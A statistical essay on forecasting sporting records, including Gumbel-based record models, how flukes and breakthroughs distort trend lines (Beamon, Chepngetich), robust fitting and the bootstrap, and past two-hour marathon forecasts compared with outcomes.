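The rate rises as the trend μ(*t*) approaches the mark *r*. If the trend is constant over a year, the chance that nobody beats *r* that year is exp(−e^(−(*r* − μ)/σ)). Smith's likelihood uses the same Gumbel probability for a year without a new record, so the two models agree.

For records *r*₁, *r*₂, … on dates *t*₁, *t*₂, …, the likelihood again has two kinds of factor. Each record contributes the rate at which results of exactly that quality occur on that date, (1/σ) exp(−(*r*ᵢ − μ(*t*ᵢ))/σ). Each gap between records contributes the probability that nobody beat the standing record during it:

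exp(−∫ exp(−(*r*ᵢ − μ(*t*))/σ) d*t*)

where the integral runs from the date of one record to the date of the next. Adam and Tawn used the general version of these formulas, with the shape parameter included.

Using the trend from the Olympics, they estimated a spread of 5.32 seconds (standard error 0.79) and a shape of −0.202 (0.089). The 95% interval for the shape is about −0.38 to −0.03, compared with −5.6 to 5.0 for the 1500 metres. It is narrower partly because they had 45 records. The spread was close to the 5.6 seconds they found for the Olympic winning times.

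The fitted model can simulate a history of records by drawing the waiting time until the next record, then the margin by which it beats the old one, and repeating both steps until the end of the period. The 33 simulated histories had between 34 and 50 swimming records each, with an average of 43, close to the actual 45. More than 80% of the actual records were between the fastest and slowest simulated records for their date. With 33 simulations, about 94% would be expected to fall within that range if the model were right. The shortfall isn't conclusive, because when one record falls outside the range, the next ones tend to as well.

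The proxy is a weak point. The Olympics are held at most every four years and were cancelled in 1916, 1940 and 1944, so the curve has to bridge long gaps. The winner of a final is also trying to beat seven other swimmers, and may well be slower than the fastest swimmer of that year. A proxy with the right slope but the wrong height still distorts the estimates, because a larger spread has to make up for the difference. The close match in the number of records suggests that the error was small here. Adam and Tawn also kept only the last record of each year, so they did not test the main advantage of exact dates.

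### Using more than the best result

Annual bests are also a small selection of results, so other competitors' results, if available, help to estimate both the trend and the scatter more precisely. In *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory*, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2019) modelled the 200 best times in each of 34 swimming events between 2001 and 2018, with one time per swimmer in each event. Their likelihood has the same form as the one for record dates, but the time a swim has to beat to enter the data is fixed. In a record series, that time gets harder to beat with every record and soon excludes almost everyone.

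Progress then appears in the number of fast swims as well as in the times. In the men's 100 metre butterfly, the number of swims in the top 200 jumped in 2008 and 2009, when the rules allowed full-body suits that reduce drag. The model has a separate term for the suits, so the jump need not distort the general trend. But part of the long-term rise in the number of fast swims comes from the database, which covers only important competitions in some of the early years. Record lists are much less prone to this problem because they are better documented.

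Weightlifting shows that even a complete list of bests can mislead. A lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts and declares each weight in advance. The official result for each lift is the heaviest success. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) gives the example of a lifter who succeeds at 180 and 185 kilograms and then fails at 190. The result is 185, but the lifter might have managed 188. Leonelli therefore modelled all 117,892 attempts, including failures, by 5,040 athletes at 141 competitions between 2017 and 2026. He defined an athlete's capability on a given day as the weight the athlete would lift on half of first attempts.

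Fitting the same distribution to only each day's best lifts put the ceiling for men 6 kilograms higher in one lift and 12 kilograms higher in the other. These estimates are too high because some athletes get lucky at a weight they would usually miss, so their best lift overstates their capability. The correction depends partly on outside evidence, because Leonelli could not estimate the amount of luck in a single attempt from competition results and instead set it using studies of how consistently people perform in strength tests.

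His data also lack the breaks in the official record series. Weightlifting abolished its weight categories and every standing world record in 2018, and has redrawn the categories since. A forecaster using records would have to start again after each change. Leonelli treated bodyweight as a continuous quantity, so he could compare lifters across the changes.

Using more results doesn't always help forecast a trend. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) decided against extrapolating the world record because it provides so few data. They instead used 25,244 times run by 5,618 men, and estimated that the fastest possible 100 metres is 9.56 seconds, just under Usain Bolt's 9.58. But they pooled the years from 1991 to 2023 without including a trend over time, so their estimate describes what sprinters could run under present conditions and can't predict when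 a given time will be run.

If there is a trend, the forecaster still has to choose its shape, and extra results may not settle that choice. In *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, Mabe and Smith (2026) examined whether Ruth Chepngetich's time of under 2 hours 10 minutes at the 2024 Chicago Marathon was implausibly fast. They collected the 20 best women's times from each Chicago race since 1998 and used the fastest 5, 10, 15 or 20 per year. Each of these times contributes a density to the likelihood, and one further factor gives the probability that no other runner beat the slowest of them.

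A straight trend fitted to the ten best times of each earlier year gave about a 1% chance of a winning time under 2:10 in 2024. Allowing the slope to change in 2016, just before new running shoes came on the market, raised the chance to 25%. Going from the five best times to the 20 best changed the first figure from 0.4% to 1.4% and the second from 10% to 32%, so the choice of trend mattered far more than the number of results. The model with a change of slope fitted clearly better, but the data did not establish 2016 as the year of the change. Moving the change to 2013 cut the 25% chance to 7%.

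## How one fluke or one breakthrough changes each trend line

A result as far ahead of the trend as Chepngetich's may be a one-off or the start of faster progress. The two cases call for very different forecasts, but on the day of the result each trend line looks the same in both.

The annual bests in the made-up contest were 50, 53, 52, 57, 58, 60, 61, 66 and 65. The table gives the least-squares slope, in points per year, after various changes to those results.

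| Change | Annual bests | Running best | Record-setters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Year 3 is 67 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 8.50 |
| Year 9 is 80 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| Year 9 is 80, then 69, 71, 73 | 2.36 | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| Year 9 is 80, then 84, 86, 88 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Year 9 is 50 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 2.02 |

### An early fluke

For annual bests the effect of a fluke has a short formula. Raising the result of year *s* by δ changes the slope by

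δ(*s* − *t̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

The fluke adds 15 points in year 3, two years before the middle of the series, so it changes the slope by 15 × (−2)/60, or −0.5. The forecast for year 10 falls only slightly, from 68.0 to 67.2, because the fluke also raises the whole line. A fluke in year 5, the middle year, would raise the line without changing its slope.

The fluke distorts the line through the records much more. Nobody beats 67 in the remaining six years, so the five results from years 4 to 8 that would otherwise have been records no longer count. That leaves 50, 53 and 67 in three successive years, and a line fitted to them reaches 125 in year 10. If the best result of year 10 is then an ordinary 69, it becomes the fourth record and the slope drops by almost four-fifths, from 8.50 to 1.82.

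The running best jumps to 67 and then stays there for seven years. A straight line fitted to it has a slope of 1.83, which looks about right, but partly by coincidence. The line's height is less accurate, at 72.7 for year 10.

### A fluke in the latest year

A fluke distorts the annual-best slope most when it comes in the last year. With *n* years of data, a fluke of δ points in that year changes the slope by 6δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)). A 15-point fluke changes it by one point a year with nine years of data, but by only about 0.2 with 20.

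In year 9 all three series include the 80, so all three lines have a slope of about 3 and reach about 74.6 in year 10. The lines separate only when ordinary results follow. After three ordinary years, the annual-best slope falls to 2.36, compared with 2.09 if year 9 had been an ordinary 65. The running-best line gets steeper because its series repeats the 80 three more times at the end. The record-setter line doesn't change. The forecasts for year 13 are then 77.8 from annual bests, 85.3 from the running best and 83.4 from the record-setters, while an ordinary result that year would be about 75.

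The record series will recover eventually. At two points a year, ordinary results pass 80 in year 16, and records resume.

A freak bad year can lower an annual best, but it cannot lower a record. If a heatwave had held the best of year 9 down to 50, the annual-best slope would have halved, and neither record series would have changed. Annual bests do limit the damage from a freak good year, but they are more exposed to the luck of any single year because they respond to both unusually good and unusually bad results.

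### A breakthrough that lasts

Suppose instead that the 80 comes from a new technique that everyone adopts, and the results for the next three years are 84, 86 and 88. All three slopes are then about 3.75, which is too steep because a single straight line treats the one-time gain as part of the yearly pace. Results rose by 2.1 points a year before the jump and by 2.6 after it.

The remedy is to include a *structural break* in the model, meaning a lasting change in the trend's level or slope. Fitting a line with one upward step in year 9 gives a step of 14.4 points and a slope of 2.16 points per year. The forecast for year 13 is then 89.9, close to the 90.8 from a line through the annual bests without a step, but by year 20 the two forecasts differ by 12 points (105 against 117).

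In year 9, when the latest result is 80, the trend of the first eight years gives a forecast for year 10 of about 69 if that result was a fluke and about 82 if it was a breakthrough. The least-squares forecast of 74.7 is a poor guess in either case. A forecaster would do better to give both 69 and 82, with a probability for each.

Annual bests usually show within a year or two whether a high result was a fluke or a breakthrough. Records can also confirm a breakthrough if progress continues, because 84, 86 and 88 are all records. They are much worse at confirming a fluke. If the next three results had been 79, 78 and 79, the breakthrough would have been real and lasting, but the list of records would be the same as after a fluke followed by 69, 71 and 73.

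### Bob Beamon's long jump

At the Mexico City Olympics on 18 October 1968, Bob Beamon jumped 8.90 metres and beat the world record by 55 centimetres. According to Guinness World Records' *1968*, nobody had improved it by more than 15 centimetres before, and Beamon's own best had been 8.33 metres. He had some help from the thin air at 2,292 metres above sea level and a tailwind at the legal limit of 2 metres per second. The record lasted until Mike Powell jumped 8.95 metres in August 1991.

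The annual bests averaged 8.30 metres from 1960 to 1967 and 8.31 from 1969 to 1978, so the jump was almost certainly a fluke in the sense used here. The next table gives the slopes, in centimetres per year, of the three lines fitted to men's results from 1960 onwards. The record-setters are the best record set in each year, including Phil Shinnick's 8.33 metres from 1963, which became official only in 2021.

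| Results up to | Annual bests | Running best | Record-setters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 1978 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 1990 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

After ten years of ordinary jumps, Beamon's jump no longer affected the slope of the annual-best line, but its effect on the other two slopes had hardly changed. In 1978, extrapolating to 1985 gave 8.36 metres from annual bests, 9.40 from the running best and 10.02 from the record-setters. The best jump of 1985 was 8.62, 26 centimetres above the annual-best forecast. The record was still 8.90, so the two record lines were too high by 50 centimetres and 1.12 metres.

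The annual-best line was too low because jumpers improved. Carl Lewis, Robert Emmiyan and others raised the average annual best to 8.72 metres between 1981 and 1990, about 40 centimetres above the level of the 1970s. None of this appears in the list of world records, which has no entry between 1968 and 1991, although Emmiyan came within four centimetres of the record in 1987. A forecaster with only that list would have missed both the return to normal distances after Beamon's 1968 jump and the largest sustained improvement of the period.

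### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Fifty-five centimetres means little to someone who doesn't follow the long jump. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses a unit that works for any measure. It looked for sudden advances in the history of technology and expressed each as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier pace:

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the previous value

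In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology improves by 2 units a year and reaches 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate, and 5 years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports any discontinuity above ten years and calls those of a hundred years or more large. Because the method subtracts the years that have passed, a century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a discontinuity.

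How much one result changes a trend line depends strongly on the earlier trend, as Beamon's jump shows. The previous record of 8.35 metres dated from May 1965, about 3.4 years earlier.

| Earlier trend | Progress per year | Size of Beamon's jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–65 | 1.16 cm | 44 years |
| 1935–65 | 0.73 cm | 72 years |
| 1960–65 | 2.92 cm | 15 years |

Jesse Owens's 1935 record lasted 25 years, so a trend that starts there is slow and makes Bob Beamon's 1968 jump look enormous. Starting with Ralph Boston's first record in 1960 is also defensible, but it gives a faster trend and makes the jump look a fifth as large.

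AI Impacts lets a researcher choose the trend by judgement, within some rules. The trend should be linear or exponential unless the data clearly show another shape. Yearly progress is the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, not the slope of a fitted line. If progress seems to have sped up, a new trend generally starts only at the third point, which is a sensible defence against flukes because it takes two sudden advances in a row to raise expectations.

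In its study of land speed records, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured against a single linear trend. But when it divided the same history into several linear trends, it found four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The measure also doesn't show whether an advance will last, because it uses only past values from the record series, the best value known at each date. In the made-up contest, the 80 in year 9 is a discontinuity of 5.1 years whether the next result is 69 or 84. AI Impacts adds a separate label, "robust", for advances that a researcher judges to be clear departures from an established trend. The label guards against noisy and sparse data, but Beamon's jump would probably qualify, and that advance did not last into the following season.

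### The women's marathon record

Chepngetich's 2:09:56 in Chicago on 13 October 2024 was nearly two minutes faster than the old world record and nearly five minutes faster than her previous best. Many people suspected doping. Mabe and Smith (2025), in *Is Ruth Chepngetich’s Marathon World Record Valid?*, asked whether the earlier results made such a time implausible.

They left the 2024 race out of the data so that the record could not affect the trend it was being tested against. They then drew 5,000 sets of parameters that fitted the earlier results well and simulated 1,000 winning times for 2024 from each set. The share of simulated times under 2:10 is the probability of such a result, and it accounts for uncertainty about the trend.

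Repeating this for different starting years and numbers of runners per race gave probabilities between 0.4% and 6.3% with a steady trend, and between 2.8% and 39% when the trend could change slope in 2010, 2013 or 2016. Mabe and Smith concluded that even the lowest figures were too high to cast serious doubt on the record, and that the time alone was not evidence of drug use.

They contrasted this with Wang Junxia's 1993 record in the 3,000 metres. In an earlier analysis, Smith estimated a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that a new record in that event would be as good as Wang's. For Chepngetich's event, the chance of the winner going under 2:10 if she beat the old record was 35%, even with a steady trend. The comparison isn't quite fair to Wang, since the analysis of her record didn't include a trend.

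The Athletics Integrity Unit later announced a three-year doping ban for Chepngetich. According to its press release, *Howman* (2025), a sample she gave on 14 March 2025 contained about 3,800 nanograms per millilitre of hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that can hide other banned substances. Laboratories report the drug at 20 nanograms per millilitre or above. She admitted the violation and said she had taken her housemaid's medicine. The unit found that explanation "hardly credible" and continued to investigate suspicious material from her phone.

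Her earlier results stand, including the women's marathon world record. In October 2026, The Irish Times' *Athletics wishes it could scrub the women’s marathon world record* reported that the record stood because she had passed a test after the race. The World Anti-Doping Agency said that removing results from before the positive test, without evidence of earlier doping, might breach her rights.

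The ban doesn't refute Mabe and Smith. They tested whether the time was out of line with the trend, and drugs can contribute to a time that fits the trend. If some of the earlier runners had also doped, the trend would already include the benefit. But forecasters can't be sure what the result means, and they can't simply drop it from an official record series, where it will remain the last entry until somebody runs faster. In a series of annual bests it is one year's entry, and a forecaster can easily fit the line with and without it.

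### Resampling the records

A forecaster can use the *bootstrap* to check how much a trend depends on a few results. The forecaster draws a new data set at random from the old one, with repetition, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all. After doing this a thousand times and fitting a line to each data set, the forecaster can see from the spread of the slopes how much the estimate depends on which results were included.

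*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) applied resampling to records. It used 39 published results, dated 2007 to 2020, for quantum computers built from superconducting circuits. The two measures were the number of qubits (the machine's basic units of information) and the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. In each of 1,000 resampled data sets, Sevilla and Riedel kept only the results that improved on the best so far, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each measure, and extended both lines. They then combined the two extrapolations to estimate how many error-free qubits a machine could provide.

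Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme, would take about 4,100 error-free qubits. The median forecast for reaching that number was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. Almost all of this uncertainty came from the resampling. Sevilla and Riedel left out the scatter of results around each fitted line because it added so little.

They kept only the records because many papers describe machines that were not built to compete on these measures. Fitting all the results instead gave far later dates, since that line follows typical machines rather than the best ones. Keeping only the records left a much smaller data set. Starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 made the forecast dates substantially earlier, and they could not tell whether progress had sped up or the trend was misleading because it rested on so few points. They also repeated the forecast from several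 earlier cut-off years, and one of ten later values fell outside its 90% range. A sound method would be expected to miss about that often, but ten values are too few to rule out a fairly bad one.

Sevilla has recommended the bootstrap for record trends in general, because a single early outlier can otherwise decide the result. It does reveal the problem, but it doesn't solve it. In the made-up contest with a 67 in year 3, one can work out the bootstrap exactly:

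- In 35% of resampled data sets the fluke is missing, and the slope through the record-setters is 5 or less.
- In 41% the fluke and year 1 are both present, and the slope is 8.50.
- In 16% the fluke and year 2 are present without year 1, and the slope is 14.
- In 8% the fluke is the only record, so there is no line to fit.

The median slope is still 8.50, more than four times the true pace. The wide range shows that the estimate rests on very little evidence, but this doesn't help a forecaster who reports only the median.

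### Fits that resist outliers

*Robust regression* reduces the influence of extreme results on the trend line. A simple version, the Theil–Sen estimator, calculates the slope between every pair of years and takes the median. Nine years make 36 pairs, and a fluke in one year affects only eight of them. The comparison below uses the annual bests.

| Case | Least squares | Theil–Sen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.00 | 2.00 |
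| Year 3 is 67 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Year 9 is 80 | 3.00 | 2.27 |
| Year 9 is 80, then 69, 71, 73 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Year 9 is 80, then 84, 86, 88 | 3.77 | 3.55 |

The robust slope is closer to the underlying pace in every case with a fluke. When there is no fluke, its variance is only about 5% larger than that of the least-squares slope, given normal scatter and many years of data.

Theil–Sen works far less well on records. With the early fluke, the three remaining record-setters give pairwise slopes of 3, 8.5 and 14, with a median of 8.5 again. With the late fluke and three ordinary years, Theil–Sen on the running best gives 2.94, hardly better than the 3.15 from least squares. The running best repeats the 80 in four of the twelve years, so methods for detecting isolated values won't flag it.

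Robust fitting also treats an extreme result as a mistake or luck. In year 9 it gives less weight to the 80 whether or not the new level will last, so a forecaster who relies on it will be late to notice a breakthrough. Once the breakthrough has lasted four years, the robust line has almost the same error as least squares (last row of the table).

### Averaging the top few results

If each year's best three results are available, their average is less sensitive to one exceptional competitor. A result 15 points too high raises the average by only 5, so such a fluke in year 9 adds a third of a point to the yearly slope instead of a whole point. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a heatwave, which slows everyone.

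The average follows the leading group, though, so a forecaster who wants to predict the best result has to add back the gap between the leader and the group, and that gap can change. When one athlete finds a better technique before the others do, averaging hides the start of a real breakthrough just as it hides a fluke.

How many results to use is another open choice. Using a steady trend from 1998, Mabe and Smith estimated the probability that the fastest possible time in Chicago in 2024 was under 2:10. It was 17% with the top five runners, 3.4% with the top ten, 3.1% with the top 15 and 9.1% with the top 20. These estimates give no basis for choosing one number of runners over another.

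### Putting the break into the model

A model with a break lets the trend change from some year *s* onwards:

expected best = *a* + *bt* before year *s*

expected best = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *s*) from year *s*

Here *c* is a sudden step and *d* is a change in pace. Setting *d* to zero gives the step model that recovered a slope of 2.16 in the made-up contest. For the marathon, Mabe and Smith used the model with *c* set to zero, which allows a change in pace but no step.

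Such a model needs results from after the break, and at first there are hardly any. In year 9 the step *c* fits the 80 exactly, whatever caused that result, so the fit is no evidence of a breakthrough. A change in pace takes even longer to estimate. Mabe and Smith had six races on the new slope after the bend in 2016, and the fitted trend steepened by 1.7 minutes a year. Extending it gave a 98% probability of an eventual time under 2:10. It also allowed women's times close to the men's record of 2:00:35, which they acknowledged few people in running would believe.

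The forecaster also has to choose the year of the break. With the ten fastest runners per race, a bend in 2010 made the observed marathon times almost six times as likely as the bend in 2016 did, but it cut the chance of a winning time under 2:10 to 5.7%. A forecaster who tries every year and keeps the best fit will find breaks in series that have none, unless the significance test accounts for the search. The same problem affects tests for a break in AI progress.

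A forecaster who fits a straight line still has to choose where the data start, and that choice can have some of the same effect as adding a break to the trend. When Mabe and Smith started in 2008 instead of 1998, the straight line gave 6.3% instead of 1.1%, and the model with a break gave 12% instead of 25%. Dropping the slow early years moved the straight line's result much of the way towards that of the model with a break.

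When the data don't show whether a result is a fluke or a breakthrough, a forecaster can start from how often past trends have broken. Sevilla and Riedel cite an AI Impacts survey of 37 technological trends in which 32% had a robust discontinuity, at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts chose its cases partly because they seemed likely to contain sudden advances, so the rate for an ordinary trend may well be lower. A break is therefore unlikely in any particular year, but once an extraordinary result has arrived, the forecaster needs to compare the probability of a break with that of an equally large fluke. In the 1968 long jump, both looked nearly impossible after eight years of annual bests within 14 centimetres of one another, and only the following seasons could show which had happened.

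## Sporting forecasts compared with what happened

Researchers have published forecasts of running records since the 1960s, and many are now old enough to check. Some used records and others used annual bests. They also differed in the curve they fitted, the starting year and the question they tried to answer.

### Forecasts that assume no progress

Tryfos and Blackmore (1985) proposed an early statistical method for forecasting records from past records. According to Smith, it used generalised least squares, which allows successive records to be correlated. Smith objected that the method assumed the underlying results were independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, new records occur only by chance and become rarer over time.

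A rough calculation gives the forecast this assumption implied at the end of 1982. With Gumbel scatter and no progress, the expected record improves by σ ln *t* between year 1 and year *t*, so σ can be estimated from the improvement to date. The expected gain over the next *k* years is then σ ln((*t* + *k*)/*t*). The official 5000 metres record went from 14:36.6 in 1912 to 13:00.41 in 1982, a gain of 96 seconds in 71 years. This gives a σ of 22.6 seconds and a forecast gain of 4.3 seconds by the end of 1997. The actual gain was 20.7 seconds.

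The table repeats the calculation for five men's events. Tryfos and Blackmore fitted their model differently, so these are not their own forecasts.

| Event | First official record | Record at end of 1982 | Forecast gain by 1997 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 1:51.9 (1912) | 1:41.73 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 1500 m | 3:55.8 (1912) | 3:31.36 | 1.1 s | 4.0 s |
| Mile | 4:14.4 (1913) | 3:47.33 | 1.2 s | 2.9 s |
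| 5000 m | 14:36.6 (1912) | 13:00.41 | 4.3 s | 20.7 s |
| 10,000 m | 30:58.8 (1911) | 27:22.4 | 9.6 s | 55 s |

Only the 800 metres forecast was close. The model also estimated only about a 17% chance of a new record in each event over those 15 years, but all five records were broken.

The forecasts were furthest off for the two longest races, whose records did not depend on one or two exceptional runners. In *Speed Trends in Male Distance Running*, Kruse, Carter and colleagues (2014) analysed the 40 best performances of each year in the 5000 metres, 10,000 metres and marathon, and found cumulative improvement in all three from the 1990s to the mid-2000s.

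The use of records does not explain these misses. The mile record fell in 23 of the 70 years to 1982, and luck alone would have produced about five such years, so even a forecaster who looked only at records could have seen that luck did not account for all the new records. A forecaster who assumed no progress would also have been wrong using annual bests.

*Exploring the dynamics of sports records evolution through the gembris prediction model* compares the predictions of Gembris and colleagues' no-progress model for 2002 to 2018 with actual performances. Results in the 400 and 3000 metres followed the predictions, but those in the 100 metres, 200 metres and marathon deviated significantly.

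### The mile

In 1965 the Oxford physiologist B. B. Lloyd predicted a mile in 3 minutes 41 seconds by the year 2000. According to a newspaper report of the time, reprinted by Paleo-Future (2007), he reasoned that the record-breaking trends of the past 50 years would probably continue for the next 50. The record was then 3:53.6, and by 2000 it was 3:43.13. Lloyd had forecast a gain of 12.6 seconds in 35 years and the actual gain was 10.5, a good result for such a long forecast. His marathon forecast for 2000 was less accurate, at 2:02:00 compared with an actual record of 2:05:42.

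Smith's 1988 analysis also extended a trend in the mile, in which annual bests improved linearly from 1931 onwards. A least-squares line through the last record of each year from 1931 to 1985 falls by 0.42 seconds a year, reaching 3:39.4 in 1999 and 3:28.0 in 2026. New records came in 21 of those 55 years. At that rate, the Gumbel formulas put the trend in annual bests only about 0.8 seconds slower than the running best, so a linear forecast of annual bests would have been almost as fast as the line through the records.

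Hicham El Guerrouj ran the mile in 3:43.13 on 7 July 1999, 3.8 seconds slower than the trend line. His record then stood for 27 years. If records had continued to fall in 38% of years, as they had earlier, the chance of 26 calendar years without one would have been about four in a million. The trend had clearly changed, but the record list alone could not show whether milers had stopped improving or become slower.

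Josh Kerr broke the mile record in London on 18 July 2026. World Athletics' *Kerr breaks world mile record with 3:42.66 in London* (2026) gives the time with an asterisk, the usual sign that a mark still awaits ratification. He took 0.47 seconds off the record, slightly more than one year's progress on the old trend, but his time was almost 15 seconds slower than that trend projected for 2026. World Athletics' *Mile world record* reports 19 improvements since Roger Bannister first broke four minutes in 1954, 18 of them in the first 45 years.

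Smith found only a slight improvement in the marathon after 1965. The record fell by just 82 seconds between 1969 and 1985. At that pace it would have reached about 2:03:42 in 2026, more than four minutes slower than the actual record. Extending the recent trend in records therefore gave times that were far too slow in the marathon but far too fast in the mile.

Some researchers blamed the data for poor forecasts. *Prediction of world records in athletics and swimming by a time-series analysis* used records from 1945 to 1977 to forecast those of 1978 to 1984 with the Box–Jenkins method, which predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors. Errors of up to 5% were considered acceptable, but only some track events met that standard, and the thesis concludes that forecasts from world records were unsatisfactory. This result does not show that annual bests would have given better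 forecasts.

### Which marathons count

If any run over the distance counts, the first marathon under two hours was Eliud Kipchoge's 1:59:40.2 in Vienna in October 2019. Joyner, in *Why Marathons Are Getting Faster*, explains that this was not a world record because the event was not a sanctioned race and Kipchoge had a team of rotating pacemakers. Running behind them reduced his air resistance, and fresh runners could replace tired ones. In an ordinary race, the pacemakers start with everyone else and drop out when they can't keep up the pace.

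The organisers had also picked a favourable course and kept several dates and starting times open in case of bad weather, according to The Economist's *Eliud Kipchoge’s historic sub-two-hour marathon will carry an asterisk*. Kipchoge ran almost two minutes faster than his official record of 2:01:39 from the year before. He may also have been fitter, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the conditions, but it is large compared with the record's yearly progress.

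A marathon course also has to meet rules: its start and finish can be no more than half the race distance apart in a straight line, and it can drop by no more than one metre per kilometre on average. These limits stop runners from gaining too much from a tailwind or a downhill route. In 2011 Geoffrey Mutai ran 2:03:02 in Boston, the fastest marathon until then. It was not a record because the Boston course runs from one point to another (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015). The official record that year was Patrick Makau's 2:03:38 in Berlin.

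The official record normally equals the best of the annual bests so far, but eligibility rules can make the two differ. For 2011, a list of fastest times has a better entry than the record list. A forecaster who combines the two series has to apply the same rules to both.

A question about the first marathon under two hours also has to specify which runs count. Shortly before the Vienna run, the data scientist Simon Angus wrote in Medical Xpress (2019) that Kipchoge would probably succeed, and repeated his forecast of a 10% chance in May 2032 for official events. The two forecasts don't conflict, because the Vienna run was not an official event.

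Sabastian Sawe ran the first official marathon under two hours in London on 26 April 2026. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms his 1:59:30 as a world record, 65 seconds faster than Kelvin Kiptum's 2:00:35 from October 2023. Yomif Kejelcha (1:59:41) and Jacob Kiplimo (2:00:28) also beat the old record in the same race. One runner's exceptional day is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the course and weather they shared could have helped all three.

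### Forecasts of the two-hour marathon

Ortlund, Hudson and Martin (2012), in *Countdown To The First Sub-2:00:00*, offer the most useful comparison because they fitted the same curve to annual bests and to records. Their data ran from 1924 to 2011. They had two lists of annual bests, one from David Martin and one from the Association of Road Racing Statistics (ARRS), which differed mainly in which early courses their compilers trusted. Their curve was

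*Y* = (*Y*₀ − *P*)e^(−*KX*) + *P*

where *Y* is the finishing time, *X* is the year, *Y*₀ sets the starting level and *P* is the fastest possible time. The distance from *P* shrinks by a constant percentage each year, in this case 1.5% to 1.7%.

| Series | Fastest possible time | Predicted first run under two hours | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual bests, Martin | 1:50:54 | 2029 | 3 years |
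| Annual bests, ARRS | 1:52:56 | 2032 | 6 years |
| Records | 1:54:15 | 2035 | 9 years |

The annual bests did better here, but the two lists of them gave dates three years apart because they differed on races before the Second World War. The later date was also three years from the one given by records, so that difference between the lists mattered as much as switching to records.

Records are ahead of the trend in annual bests, but the record curve reached two hours last because it was flatter. In 2002 it was at 2:04:20, compared with 2:04:40 for Martin's annual bests, but by 2028 it was 44 seconds behind. The early annual bests were scattered well behind the record, so annual bests had further to fall over the whole period, which helps to explain their steeper curve. After the record of 2:26:42 in 1935, the annual bests of the next six years were between 48 seconds and almost six minutes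 slower. Between 2000 and 2010, no annual best was more than about a minute and a half slower than the record.

The records gave the best fit, with an *r*² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of 0.95, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the annual bests. Ortlund and her co-authors were not surprised, because record times can only fall, and they still slightly preferred the annual bests. They pointed out that every curve came within 1% of the last five records, but those records were part of the data. An error of 1% in the record marathon time is also large, at about 74 seconds, when the record had to fall by only 3 minutes 38 seconds to reach two hours.

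Two years later, the *Significance* article fitted a straight line to the speeds of annual bests from 1988 to 2014. Its author left out older results because the population of elite runners had changed so much that including them would have biased the forecast, even though it would have reduced the standard errors. Sawe's run came four years before the start of the 2030–2037 range for the annual best. It fits the author's looser remark that the record might come a few years earlier. A single fast year does not show that the typical annual best is under two hours.

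Weiss and colleagues were much more cautious in *One hundred and fifty years of sprint and distance running* (2016). They judged long-term trends in season bests inconclusive about whether anyone would run a marathon in under two hours before 2100. A runner did so ten years after the article was published. They also predicted that several middle- and long-distance records might fall within two or three decades, and Joshua Cheptegei broke the 5000 and 10,000 metre records in 2020. They had warned, too, that scatter around their trends might bring unexpected records.

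Forecasts from records were late as well. Downey (2023), in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, fitted a straight line to record speeds since 1970. Before Kiptum's run, the line put the first two-hour marathon in 2036, plus or minus five years. Adding his run moved the date to 2033, plus or minus six, and a line through the records since 1998 gave 2032, plus or minus five. Sawe's run was just outside both updated ranges, although Downey had said he would bet on the early end. A forecast made at Monash University in the same month, for March 2027, missed by only about 11 months. By then the record was 35 seconds from two hours, so neither forecast can be fairly compared with those from 2012 or 2014.

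| Forecast | Series | Model | Data to | Forecast date for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortlund and colleagues | Annual bests, 1924 on | Curve with a limit | 2011 | 2029 or 2032 |
| Ortlund and colleagues | Records, 1924 on | Curve with a limit | 2011 | 2035 |
| Significance | Annual bests, 1988 on | Straight line in speed | 2014 | 2030–2037 for the annual best |
| Downey | Records, 1970 on | Straight line in speed | 2023 | 2033 ± 6 |
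| Downey | Records, 1998 on | Straight line in speed | 2023 | 2032 ± 5 |

One of the closest long-range forecasts was based on physiology. In 1989 Péronnet and Thibault predicted a marathon in 1:59:36 in 2028, six seconds slower and two years later than Sawe's run. *How Good Can We Get?* describes how they modelled a runner's power from quantities such as peak aerobic power and studied how these had changed since early in the twentieth century. By contrast, Liu and Schutz (1998) predicted that the marathon record would never fall below two hours. They forecast 2:02:39 for 2050, but Kipchoge ran a minute faster than that in 2018.

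### What Angus's odds meant

Angus (2019), in *A Statistical Timetable for the Sub–2-Hour Marathon*, gave odds as well as dates. He fitted the official records since 1950 with a curve that approaches a limit, then calculated prediction intervals, which show where a single future result might fall. Confidence intervals are narrower because they cover only the uncertainty about the average trend.

Outside's *How Likely Is a Sub-Two Hour Marathon in 2020?* gave the odds of an official marathon under two hours as 1 in 34 in 2020, 1 in 12 in 2030, 1 in 10 in May 2032 and 1 in 6 in 2040. In Monash Lens' *How long before someone breaks the two-hour barrier in the men's marathon?*, Angus added odds of 1 in 4 in 2054. The chance that it would ever happen was about 1 in 2.

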